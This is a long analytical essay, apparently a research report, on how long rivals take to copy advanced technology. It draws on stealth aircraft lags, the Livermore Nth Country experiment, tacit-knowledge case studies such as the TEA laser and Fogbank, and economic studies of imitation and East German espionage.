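Engineers who had a jet engine or a bomber to examine built a working copy within about two years. Stealth aircraft, which radar can detect only at short range, took far longer to copy. The United States first flew one in December 1977. Russia flew its first stealth fighter in January 2010, and China followed a year later. Yet a Soviet physicist had published part of the theory in 1962, and after the 1991 Gulf War every air force knew that stealth worked.

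### How an aircraft hides from radar

Engineers measure the strength of an aircraft's radar echo by its *radar cross-section*, the cross-sectional area of a metal ball that would return the same echo. The radio waves spread out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. Each trip weakens them by the square of the distance, so the echo weakens by the fourth power.

This rule discouraged designers for years. Halving an aircraft's cross-section shortens the range at which radar detects it by only about a sixth, and Brow writes that most designers in the early 1970s thought it wasn't worth the effort. In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to cut the detection range to a tenth, which meant making the cross-section 10,000 times smaller (Westwick, 2021, *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*). A radar that could detect an ordinary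 aircraft at 200 kilometres would detect the new one only at 20.

Most of the reduction in radar reflection comes from the aircraft's shape. A flat metal surface acts like a mirror, returning a radar beam to its source only if the beam hits it squarely. An ordinary rounded fuselage nearly always has some patch that faces the radar. Lockheed built its F-117 attack aircraft from flat panels, tilted to reflect radar in other directions. Northrop later found curves that worked for its B-2 bomber. Coatings also absorb part of the remaining energy and turn it into heat.

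Stealthy shapes tend to fly badly. The F-117 needed a computer to make constant small corrections faster than a pilot could. It also needed an extremely smooth surface. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, cite an account in which three loose screws that stuck out less than an eighth of an inch were enough to spoil an aircraft's stealth.

### A Soviet theory in American aircraft

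Designers choosing a shape had to calculate its radar echo before they built it. The existing theory had gaps, especially at edges, where waves scatter in complicated ways. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute, found a way to fill them and published it openly. The US Air Force had his work translated in 1971 as part of a routine programme for Soviet technical literature. Westwick thinks Northrop's engineers got the most from it, while Brow considers it central to Lockheed's winning bid. Both companies also had computer programs that modelled an aircraft as a collection of simple shapes and added up their echoes.

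Soviet engineers could have read Ufimtsev's theory nine years before the Americans did, so not having it cannot explain why they built no stealth aircraft. Germany similarly had a patent describing the cavity magnetron but did little with the idea.

### When rivals learned that stealth worked

Lockheed won the contract for a prototype, Have Blue, in April 1976 and flew it 20 months later. The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced in August 1980 that the United States had stealth technology, but the Pentagon did not admit that the F-117 existed until November 1988. American pilots first used it in combat in Panama in December 1989. On 17 January 1991 they flew it over Baghdad, through one of the densest air defences in the world. Iraq did not shoot down any F-117s during the Gulf War. According to Brow, F-117s flew about 2% of the attack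 missions in that war and hit nearly 40% of the strategic targets.

It is hard to say exactly when rivals learned that stealth worked. The Soviets knew about the research by 1975 from the American trade press. But a rumour of research into smaller radar echoes is of little use if everyone believes that small reductions are pointless. Alan Brown, a Lockheed engineer quoted by Brow, said that one purpose of secrecy was "to deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved".

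By that standard the secret held up fairly well. Westwick notes that published estimates of the B-2's cross-section ran from 5 square metres down to a millionth of a square metre. By the fourth-power rule, a radar would detect an aircraft at the top of that range from 47 times as far away as one at the bottom. A Soviet planner who knew the B-2 existed still could not tell whether it would be a minor problem or would transform air warfare. The Gulf War publicly answered that question, so January 1991 is probably the best date for the demonstration.

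### The Chinese and Russian lags

China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, according to Gilli and Gilli, or in the early 2000s, according to Brow. The aircraft, the J-20, first flew in January 2011 and entered service in the autumn of 2017. China had announced in 2009 that it would be operational between 2017 and 2019, according to the Mitchell Institute. Russia started work on its own stealth fighter in 2002, flew it in January 2010, and delivered the first production aircraft, by then called the Su-57, in December 2020.

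The table gives the lags in years, rounded. F-22 is the American stealth fighter that the J-20 most resembles.

| Counting from | J-20 first flight | J-20 in service | Su-57 first flight | Su-57 in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue's first flight, December 1977 | 33 | 40 | 32 | 43 |
| American announcement, August 1980 | 30 | 37 | 29 | 40 |
| F-117 in service, 1983 | 27 | 34 | 26 | 37 |
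| Gulf War, January 1991 | 20 | 27 | 19 | 30 |
| F-22 in service, December 2005 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 15 |
| Rival's own start, late 1990s or 2002 | about 13 | about 19 | about 8 | about 19 |

The copying lag from first flight to first flight is 33 years for China and 32 for Russia. But the bottom row shows that the F-22 took the United States about 20 years from the start of the project to service, and the J-20 took China about the same. So about half of China's 40 years, and more than half of Russia's 43, passed before each country started its own project. Most of the differences between countries in building the hydrogen bomb also came from when they committed to it.

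By late 2026 China's stealth programme was far larger than Russia's. *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (Balestrieri, 2026) reports that open-source trackers estimate about 500 J-20s are in service. China has also launched a second type, the J-35, by catapult from an aircraft carrier. Russia ordered 76 Su-57s in 2019 and had received a few dozen at most by 2025.

### What spies and a wreck supplied

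American courts have established much less about stolen stealth technology than officials and analysts have reported. In August 2010, a federal jury in Hawaii convicted Noshir Gowadia, a former Northrop engineer who had worked on the B-2's propulsion. He had helped China design an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder to detect. In March 2016, Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, pleaded guilty in California to conspiring with two people in China to hack American defence contractors, including Boeing. Prosecutors said the targets included data on the F-22 and the F-35, a newer American stealth fighter.

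These cases prove that China got help from an experienced engineer and that people working with Su went after relevant files, but not that anyone used the files to design the J-20. Su's conspiracy ran from 2008 to 2014, so some of the files were stolen after the J-20 had flown and could have helped only with later versions.

The evidence for the larger thefts comes from reports. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (2014), prepared for a congressional commission, the Washington security analyst James Lewis describes the 2002 hacking of a US military facility that was researching stealth and the 2007 loss of F-35 technology from a contractor. Gilli and Gilli also describe intrusions into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, which gave hackers about 50 terabytes of data, including fighter designs.

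Lewis thought China would probably have needed "years longer" to produce a stealth fighter without spying. He gave no calculation, so his estimate of the time saved is vaguer than any of those for the Soviet atomic bomb. He also credited China's heavy investment in research and the Western aircraft companies that had taught Chinese workers to machine and weld to Western standards.

Rivals also had a physical example to study. On 27 March 1999, a Serbian missile brought down an F-117. A museum in Belgrade displays some of the wreckage, but it is less clear how much went abroad. Lewis says that China acquired part of the aircraft, while Gilli and Gilli write as if it acquired all of it.

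Either way, the wreck was probably less useful than the Nene engines or the stranded B-29s had been. Chemists could analyse the coating and engineers could measure the flat panels, but those panels solved a 1970s design problem, and the J-20 does not use them. The wreck also could not show how Lockheed had calculated the shape, or how its workers had kept the coatings stable as temperature and humidity changed.

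### The argument from complexity

Gilli and Gilli offer the best-known explanation for why all this help did not produce a quick copy. They argue that a copier gains an advantage over an inventor only if it can easily acquire the skills and factories needed to use a foreign design and the inventor's know-how spreads quickly. They think both conditions held for weapons around 1900, but that the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined them.

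A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of pairs of parts that could conflict grows much faster, from about 45,000 with 300 parts to about 45 billion with 300,000. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

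The knowledge is also spread across more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector can reveal only a small part of it. Much of what these engineers know comes from years of testing and repair, so a good deal of it is tacit and isn't in the files a hacker can steal.

The historical comparison is with HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete in 1906. Germany copied it within three to five years, even though Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the navy, had ignored intelligence about the new type and obstructed German research on turbines. By 1910 or 1911 German companies were making modern turbines without foreign partners. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two navies had similar hit rates, 2.45% for British shells and 2.3% for German ones. China had more money than Germany had, faster growth and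 far better access to foreign technology, so if copying were still easy, it should have copied stealth aircraft faster than Germany copied the *Dreadnought*.

Public knowledge and spying did not let China catch up quickly, and the engines are the strongest evidence. A fighter like the F-22 needs engines that can *supercruise*, or keep it above the speed of sound without burning extra fuel in the exhaust. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. The engine intended for its J-20 stealth fighter exploded in a ground test in 2015, and the aircraft entered service with an older, weaker one. An earlier Chinese fighter, copied from the Russian Su-27, had engines that at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. Soviet engineers had a milder version of this problem with turbine blades in 1947.

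The evidence on software is weaker. Chinese media reported problems with the J-20's flight control software, and Gilli and Gilli infer that the programs for radar and for combining sensor data must have worse problems, because they are harder to write. This is plausible, but no outsider has seen the code. Gilli and Gilli also say that the small wings near the J-20's nose increase its radar echo from the front and that its sides and rear are easy to detect, but the radar cross-sections of both fighters are secret.

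The paper puts the J-20 at $100–120 million and the F-22 at $143 million and calls this a saving of 14 to 20%, but those prices give a saving of 16 to 30%. Neither range is strong evidence about copying, because wages and accounting differ between China and the United States.

A more serious problem with comparing the battleship and the fighter is that the originals took very different lengths of time to develop. Britain designed and built *Dreadnought* in about two years, and Germany took longer than that to copy it. The F-22 took about 20 years, and China, starting from Soviet designs of the 1950s and 1960s, needed about as long for the J-20. Complexity has clearly made advanced weapons slower to build for everybody, but the argument depends on copying having become slower *relative to inventing*, which is less clear. In the argument's favour, the German ships matched the British ones in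 battle, and nobody has shown that the J-20 matches the F-22.

The United States stopped making the F-22 in 2011, and a study commissioned in 2017 found that restarting production would cost $10 billion. Gilli and Gilli take this to mean that even the inventor can hardly copy its own aircraft. But a restart also means paying for tools and finding suppliers again, so the cost does not measure how much knowledge had been lost.

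### The critics, and events since 2019

Gilli and Gilli had criticized the political scientist Michael Horowitz, among others, for underrating how hard copying is. Horowitz had warned that military technology might become increasingly "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded in the same journal, which published their letter and Gilli and Gilli's answer together as *Correspondence* (2019).

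Another critic, Robert Farley, objected that China might be behind the United States in stealth but was ahead of everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli replied that second place may be worth little, because a stealth fighter has to evade the enemy's sensors and a few badly tightened fasteners can make it detectable. They also found the slow spread of stealth more remarkable than China's lead over other countries, given that the physics was public and the first aircraft had been in service for 30 years.

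Later events have partly contradicted Gilli and Gilli. In November 2018 three of the four J-20s at China's main air show flew with Russian engines, which they took as a sign that the Chinese substitutes were unreliable. A Chinese engine, the WS-10C, is now standard on production aircraft. The Bangladeshi newspaper Naya Diganta reported in July 2026 that China had gone from about 50 J-20s in 2019 to between 300 and 500, and could build 120 a year. The United States built only 187 F-22s, although Lockheed has also delivered more than 1,000 F-35s to the United States and its allies. China would not be building J-20s at that rate if it could barely make them.

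They have been right so far about the best engine. The WS-15, which is meant to give the J-20 supercruise, reportedly flew on a prototype in 2023. But Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, found that the two upgraded J-20As seen rehearsing for the air show in December 2026 still had WS-10 engines. It is unclear how many WS-15s are in service, if any. Newdick suggests that the new engine may still have problems, or that the latest WS-10s may be good enough. If the trouble is technical, China has still not fully matched the F-22's engines more than two decades after that aircraft entered service.

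The record also suggests that theft does not let a rival copy a modern weapon quickly. China had a wreck, stolen files, Russian engines and plenty of money, but it still put the J-20 into service 12 years after the F-22. By 2026 it seems to have gained the ability to build a good stealth fighter in large numbers, though the size of the fleet cannot show how close that fighter comes to the American one.

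### Countering stealth instead of copying it

None of this explains why China and Russia started so late. Brow argues that the Soviet Union had the science and industry to build stealth aircraft but chose to improve its air defences instead. By 1987, according to the US defense secretary, the Soviets had already spent the equivalent of more than $120 billion on such defences because American aircraft could get through. This choice suited Soviet doctrine, which had long centred on nuclear weapons and defending the country's own airspace.

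But Brow's evidence that the Soviets could have built stealth aircraft is weak. He relies on an index of national power in which the Soviet Union of the 1980s scored above the United States. The index counts things such as steel, energy use and population, which have little to do with flight software or radar-absorbing coatings. Other evidence suggests they could not have. Spies told the Soviets how the US Navy made quiet propellers for submarines, but Gilli and Gilli report that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

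Kelly Johnson, who founded Lockheed's secret design shop, went further and said the Soviets could not have built his SR-71 spy plane even from the blueprints, because they could not work titanium. Groves made a similar claim about the blueprints for Oak Ridge. Johnson's claim deserves similar doubt, since Soviet shipyards were building titanium-hulled submarines from the 1960s.

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, eleven months after the Gulf War began and just when its air force had seen what stealth could do. After that, the Soviet choice no longer mattered. Russia inherited the engineers but lacked money, and it did not start the Su-57 for another decade. This shortage probably explains most of the Russian delay, and it is also consistent with the small number of aircraft built since.

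China's case is different because its economy was growing fast. The Gulf War changed Chinese thinking about air power, but in 1991 China's aircraft industry had experience only with old Soviet designs and would have struggled to build a stealth fighter. China also had a cheaper option in missiles and layered air defences meant to keep American forces at a distance. Brow describes how China, like Russia, put its main effort into these.

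Brow dates the end of the general American advantage from stealth to 2002, 11 years after the Gulf War and 15 years before the J-20 entered service. The date is shaky because it is the year a Washington think tank published its first public papers on defences against stealth, and no one had yet shown that these could reliably detect a B-2. But better radar and signal processing have eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft, as Gilli and Gilli themselves wrote in War on the Rocks. An advantage can therefore shrink well before a rival copies the technology, and a rival that expects this has less reason to hurry.

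## Experiments and interviews on knowledge that documents do not carry

Gilli and Gilli's account of stealth aircraft depends on tacit knowledge. But the history of stealth is not enough to tell how much a lack of tacit knowledge delays a copier, because China and Russia also started late and had trouble with engines or money. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory ran something closer to a controlled test. It gave a few physicists access to a library, but kept them from talking to its bomb designers, to see what they would produce.

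### The Nth Country Experiment

The laboratory was at Livermore in California, one of the two places where the United States designed nuclear weapons. Officials were worried about which country, the "Nth", might get the bomb next. In May 1964 David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, began working half-time on a bomb design. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) includes the physicists' own account of how little they knew. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember having heard of implosion.

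They could use anything that was not secret. When they needed an experiment or a large calculation, they wrote to a committee of laboratory staff, which acted as the imaginary country's support teams and replied in writing. The organisers required written exchanges so that nobody could give a hint by raising an eyebrow. The committee volunteered no information. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compare it to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the traveller is heading the wrong way.

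The laboratory expected the work to take a year. The physicists had their first complete design after 19 months, in December 1965, and submitted the final one a year later. Because they worked mostly part-time, they spent a total of three person-years, almost half of it on the final report and other paperwork. They wrote that if they had known how long the final version would take, they would have submitted the earlier one.

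Nobody built the bomb. Two Livermore physicists checked the design with the laboratory's computer programs, which the designers had never been allowed to use. They got different figures and thought the designers were too confident about the size of the explosion, but the laboratory still counted the experiment as a success. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that published newly released papers on the project, Frank told the designers that their bomb would have been of the same order as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

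The experiment covered only one of the four parts of a copying lag, the search for a design. The three physicists were to assume that workshops could make any material into any shape, and they did not have to build a plant or train anyone. According to an appendix, a plutonium reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff to run them.

Even as a test of design, the experiment was limited, because it had no comparison group and the team was unusually good. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The team also named two advantages it had over wartime Los Alamos: it knew that a bomb could be built, and it could read 20 years of open publications on explosives and reactors. The experiment cannot show how much each of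 these factors helped. The committee's experienced staff also supplied some of the skill that a real country would have had to find for itself.

The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that only people trained by bomb designers can design a bomb. It also lends some support to J. Robert Oppenheimer's guess of May 1942, quoted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff, but many of them worked on casting, machining, explosives and electronics, which the Livermore rules mostly excluded.

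### A laser that nobody could build from papers

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a much cheaper device, the TEA laser, which people did have to build. It is a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure, and its parts cost between £500 and £2,000. A Canadian defence laboratory got one working in early 1968 and a better version that autumn, and kept both secret for two years. Most British physicists in the field first heard that the laser worked from a short note in the *New Scientist* in January 1970.

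In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that had one, or taken on someone who had worked there. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up. Yet anyone who had already built the simpler version of the laser could make another in a few days.

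Laboratories failed partly because authors left things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done it, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, much as the Livermore committee did with Dobson and Selden. The withheld knowledge was explicit, so judging by the failures alone would overstate how much of the knowledge was tacit.

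But even willing teachers left out things they did not know were important. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that one electrical lead in a laser had to be short. People who had seen a working laser copied the metal frame that held a heavy component close to the electrode, but people working from a circuit diagram put the component on the bench. This made the lead too long, and their lasers did not work. Once someone notices this, they can explain it in one sentence, as with the needle bearing that made gas centrifuges practical.

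Some of what the experts passed on was wrong. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and created the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British group found the machining impossible. Another cut the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the groups could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. This is one of the few estimates of the time and money lost for lack of a piece of practical knowledge, though it covers only one part of one device.

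A British government laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version without copying the Canadians. They were no more than six months behind, which suggests that they had it before the Canadians announced theirs. A rival already working on the same problem may therefore succeed sooner than a newcomer who has read the papers.

The delay can be much longer. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a Russian measurement of how slowly vibrations die away in a sapphire crystal. Western physicists took about 20 years to match it, though they were trying for only some of that time. The Russians hung the crystal from silk thread greased with pig fat, and the exact method was too subtle to describe. Physicists from Glasgow finally matched the result after exchanging visits with the Moscow team. Until then, others had reason to doubt the Russian figure,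 so they could not be sure the result was possible.

### What the weapons designers said

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at Edinburgh, asked whether bomb design also depends on skill of this kind. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. The designers said that even their computer programs, which by then ran to up to a million lines, left out important physics, and that it took experience to know when to trust them. One had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't.

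A new weapons designer with the right training in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer thought the United States had only about fifty good ones in the late 1980s. Factories also depended on designers to judge whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered, and Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon.

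MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the designers had an interest in saying this. Many opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case to argue that only testing maintained their judgement. The designers were also talking about modern warheads with little margin for error, which need more judgement than a crude bomb does.

### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi used these interviews to argue against the saying that nobody can uninvent the bomb. Textbooks would survive nuclear disarmament, but skill lasts only while people practise it and pass it on. After a gap of perhaps two generations, nobody alive would have designed or made a weapon. A government that wanted one again would have the old drawings, but it would have to relearn the skill to use them by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why this should be easier the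 second time.

Christopher Ford, an American arms control specialist, made a similar point about countries that might disarm while planning to rebuild their weapons in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes his warning that it can be "terribly hard to re-learn" weapons design after a long break.

One objection is that people relearn faster than they first learned, because they know that the goal is reachable and which routes failed, and they have better instruments and computers. The Nth Country Experiment supports this objection for bomb design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept much of it, granting that earlier programmes show how hard the task is, that civil nuclear power and ordinary weapons work keep related skills alive, and that someone might find a simpler route to a crude bomb. Given these concessions, disarmament would delay a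 new bomb but would not return the world to its position in 1942.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence is the early record of Livermore. The laboratory opened in September 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents, but few of its staff had designed a weapon and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Its first two bombs, tested in the spring of 1953, barely exploded, and its first hydrogen bomb in 1954 gave less than a tenth of the expected yield. It had no success until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos, so its bombs may have failed because the new designs were bad rather than because documents were useless.

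MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the first tests of all the later nuclear powers seem to have succeeded, and they admit that this counts against their argument. A country that lacked skills it needed might be expected to fail at first. But these countries may have made their mistakes earlier, in the workshop, and tested only when they were confident. In that case, the lack of skill would have delayed their first tests.

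### Fogbank

The United States later had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the problem in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). Workers had made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records. The plant stopped work in the 1990s, and by the time the government needed more, almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left.

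The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge, recognised the danger in 2000. It planned to build a new plant and allow two years to relearn the process, but it put off developing a substitute because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first rebuilt warhead came in September 2008, a year late. The agency spent $69 million on the problem, including $22 million to fix production. Most of the rest paid for a substitute material and for keeping an idle assembly plant ready.

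GAO blames the year's delay mostly on poor management rather than lost skill. The new plant opened about a year late, after disputes over safety rules and an unrealistic building schedule. The original plan allowed two and a half years from opening the plant to finishing the first warhead, and the actual interval was about the same. Relearning therefore took roughly as long as planned, and the plant's late opening accounts for the missed date. Nobody has published how long the original workers took to learn the process, so we can't tell from Fogbank whether relearning is faster.

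*Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that campaigns for disarmament, cites a 2009 Los Alamos article that traced the bad batches of Fogbank to a missing impurity. The old raw material had contained the impurity, and the product needed it, but modern purification removed it. The original workers had not known this, so even a complete set of their notes would have left it out, and interviewing them might not have helped. The group concludes that Fogbank only needed more attention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that, according to the agency, the new material is at least as good as the old.

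### Britain with people, the Soviet Union with papers

After 1945 Britain and the Soviet Union both set out to copy the plutonium bomb, with different kinds of help. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Geoffrey Taylor, who had given the Americans much of their understanding of the physics of implosion. But in August 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from new American data. The Soviet Union had papers stolen by spies but hardly anyone who had worked on the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs helped both countries. He gave the Soviets documents and then worked at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, from 1946 until his arrest in 1950.

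If experienced people were worth much more than papers, Britain should have built its bomb faster. In the table, Britain's full commitment starts in January 1947, when it secretly decided to build one.

| | Full commitment | First full-size plutonium reactor | First test | Commitment to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 1942 | September 1944 | July 1945 | 2 years 10 months |
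| Soviet Union | August 1945 | June 1948 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | January 1947 | October 1950 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |

Britain took 21 months longer than the Soviet Union. The British figure grows by another year if we count from December 1945, when ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium.

This comparison does not show that stolen papers are more useful than experienced people. Stalin put the bomb ahead of everything else, while Britain, which was short of money and rebuilding its cities, never gave it that priority. British scientists also remembered a good deal of explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, so Britain had information as well as skill. With only two countries and this many differences between them, nobody can work out how much the returning scientists contributed.

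The dates in the middle of the table are more useful, because in all three countries between 65% and 71% of the time had passed before the first full-size reactor started. The British at Los Alamos had mostly worked on the weapon, so their experience helped least with the slowest job, which was building plants to make plutonium. Soviet designers also had to wait for plutonium.

Mackenzie and Spinardi see both countries' programmes as closer to reinventing the American bomb than to copying it. In their 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they write that the British design ended up significantly different from the original and that the work ran into many practical problems. But a team may also change a design because it sees an improvement or has different materials, so the changes do not measure how much skill was missing.

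### Where missing skill adds time

Tacit knowledge has little effect on how soon a government commits to copying a technology, since fear and knowing that the technology works are enough for that. It probably also matters little for finding a basic design, if the rival has good scientists and a large open literature. The three physicists at Livermore needed three person-years to produce a basic design, including the paperwork. The hydrogen bomb may be an exception, because the physicists saw no way to design a credible one without testing.

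Most of the added time goes into production and making the first unit. Soviet chemists had to redevelop their plutonium process, and engine builders had to find alloys and tolerances that they could not determine from the specimen. Iraq bought much of its nuclear equipment abroad, but Mackenzie and Spinardi report that it still needed time to learn to run the equipment.

The available figures range from about six months for the laser electrodes to about 20 years for the sapphire measurement, with two and a half years for both Fogbank and Livermore's first successful test. They are better read as upper limits on the delay from missing skill than as estimates of it, because some of the time in each case was due to late funding, bad designs, deliberate silence or years when nobody was trying. They also can't simply be added to a copying lag, because a rival can train designers while it builds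 its plants. Even a ten-year apprenticeship need not delay the first bomb by ten years. Missing skill delays a programme most when workers can learn only on the finished plant, as with Fogbank, because the learning can't overlap with construction.

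## Industrial leaks and espionage measured across firms

Economists have studied copying in much larger samples than single cases such as Fogbank. They have used surveys of American firms to study how companies copy each other's products, and the surviving files of East German foreign intelligence to study theft.

### How soon rivals hear

Edwin Mansfield gathered data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals knew within about 12 to 18 months, on average, that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked.

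A rival who hears of a decision learns only that a competitor thinks a project is worth the money, much as Georgii Flerov inferred from the missing physics papers that the Americans were working on a bomb. Details of how a product works are explicit knowledge. The two periods presumably start from different events, so the figures don't mean that details leak before decisions do.

Engineers are one likely channel for leaks. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, points out that much of what they need to know is too specialised to be published. Working it out alone can be slow and expensive, so they have good reason to ask peers at other firms, and the people most likely to know often work for competitors.

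These surveys are limited because firms cannot see inside their rivals. A firm may date a leak from the day it noticed, which makes the leak look slower than it was, and it cannot report leaks it never discovered. Managers may also remember leaked secrets better than kept ones, which would make leaks look faster, and nobody knows which error is larger.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how long work takes to appear in other people's citations, so it doesn't rely on memory. The typical delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are several times longer than Mansfield's one year, but the measures are compatible because people can cite a discovery only after doing and publishing work of their own. Much of the difference is probably the time between hearing of an idea and using it.

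### What imitation costs

In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) measured the time and money needed to copy 48 recent products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. They counted imitation time from the start of the copier's applied research to its first sale, and compared it with the same period for the original product. The costs included research, prototypes, factories and the start of production and marketing.

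Mansfield's later summary, *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, reports that imitation cost about 65% as much as the original on average and took about 70% as long, even though copiers could usually buy the product and see that it sold. The average is a poor guide to any one product, because for about half of the 48, imitation took either less than 40% as long as the original or longer than the original.

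For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, and the copies were no better than the originals. In many of these cases the innovator was ahead because it had long experience making related products, and its patents did not disclose what it had learned. This is the best survey evidence that tacit knowledge raises the cost of copying, although Mansfield did not try to separate tacit knowledge from unpublished facts that someone could have written down.

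Nobody had yet copied 14 of the 48 products, so the innovating firms estimated what copying them would take. These products may have been the hardest to copy, and the firms had the least evidence for those estimates. The survey also covered only legal imitation, so it doesn't measure how much time theft would have saved.

Patents often delayed rivals only briefly. Within four years of launch, rivals had copied 60% of the successful patented products. For about half of the innovations, firms thought that patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months. For two of the unpatented products, firms thought a patent would have made copying quicker and cheaper by revealing some of the essential information they had kept secret.

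An invented example shows how an early leak and a slow copy combine. A firm researches a product for two years, decides to develop it, and launches it three years later. An average copier needs 70% of those five years, or three and a half. If it starts on launch day, its version appears three and a half years after the original. If it learns of the project 15 months after the decision and starts at once, its version appears only 21 months after the original. The leak halves the lag if the copier can work as fast without a finished product to take apart, which is doubtful.

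A long delay before rivals adopt a technology is weak evidence that a secret held, because technology can also spread slowly when nobody is hiding it. Mansfield studied major new techniques in American coal, steel, railways and brewing, including a continuous mining machine and a new kind of coke oven. He found that it generally took more than ten years from a technique's first commercial use until all the large firms in the industry had begun to use it. Much of the variation depended on how profitable the technique was and how much a firm had to invest to adopt it.

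### What the Stasi's files record

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) studied theft on a much larger scale. Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist countries, and East Germany relied increasingly on its secret service, the Stasi, to get around the restrictions. A Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that 2,968 informants sent from 1968 to 1989. Half of the informants sent four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

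Stasi staff recorded the date, source and several keywords for each item before passing it to state companies and laboratories. Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industries. For example, an item with the keyword "Microelectronics" counted towards computers and electronics. That industry received about 100,000 items, three times as many as chemicals, the second-largest recipient.

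They measured how well each industry used technology by its *total factor productivity*, the part of output that the number of workers and the amount of equipment do not explain. East German leaders treated published statistics as propaganda, so the study used figures that a later researcher had reconstructed from confidential internal records. These figures are probably less distorted, but converting East German output into Western prices still required much judgement.

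For each industry, Glitz and Meyersson compared the information received over three years, relative to the industry's output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three. They controlled for lasting differences between industries, events that affected all industries in a given year, patent applications in both countries, and the initial size of the gap. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items per million euros of output, was associated with the gap narrowing by about 7% over the next three years.

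In 1989 West German productivity was on average 2.9 times East German productivity. Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the ratio would have been about 3.1 without East Germany's spying. They describe this as a difference of 6.3 percentage points, but it is a rise of about 6% in the ratio.

Glitz and Meyersson's estimate of the effect of spying grew as they revised their study. On the 2017 figures, East German productivity relative to West German would have been about 6% lower without spying, compared with 13.3% lower in the journal article (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020). Another version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* put the productivity gap 9.5% larger without spying. The estimate more than doubled between versions, so its size evidently depends a lot on how the economists set up the calculation, though the direction of the effect did not change.

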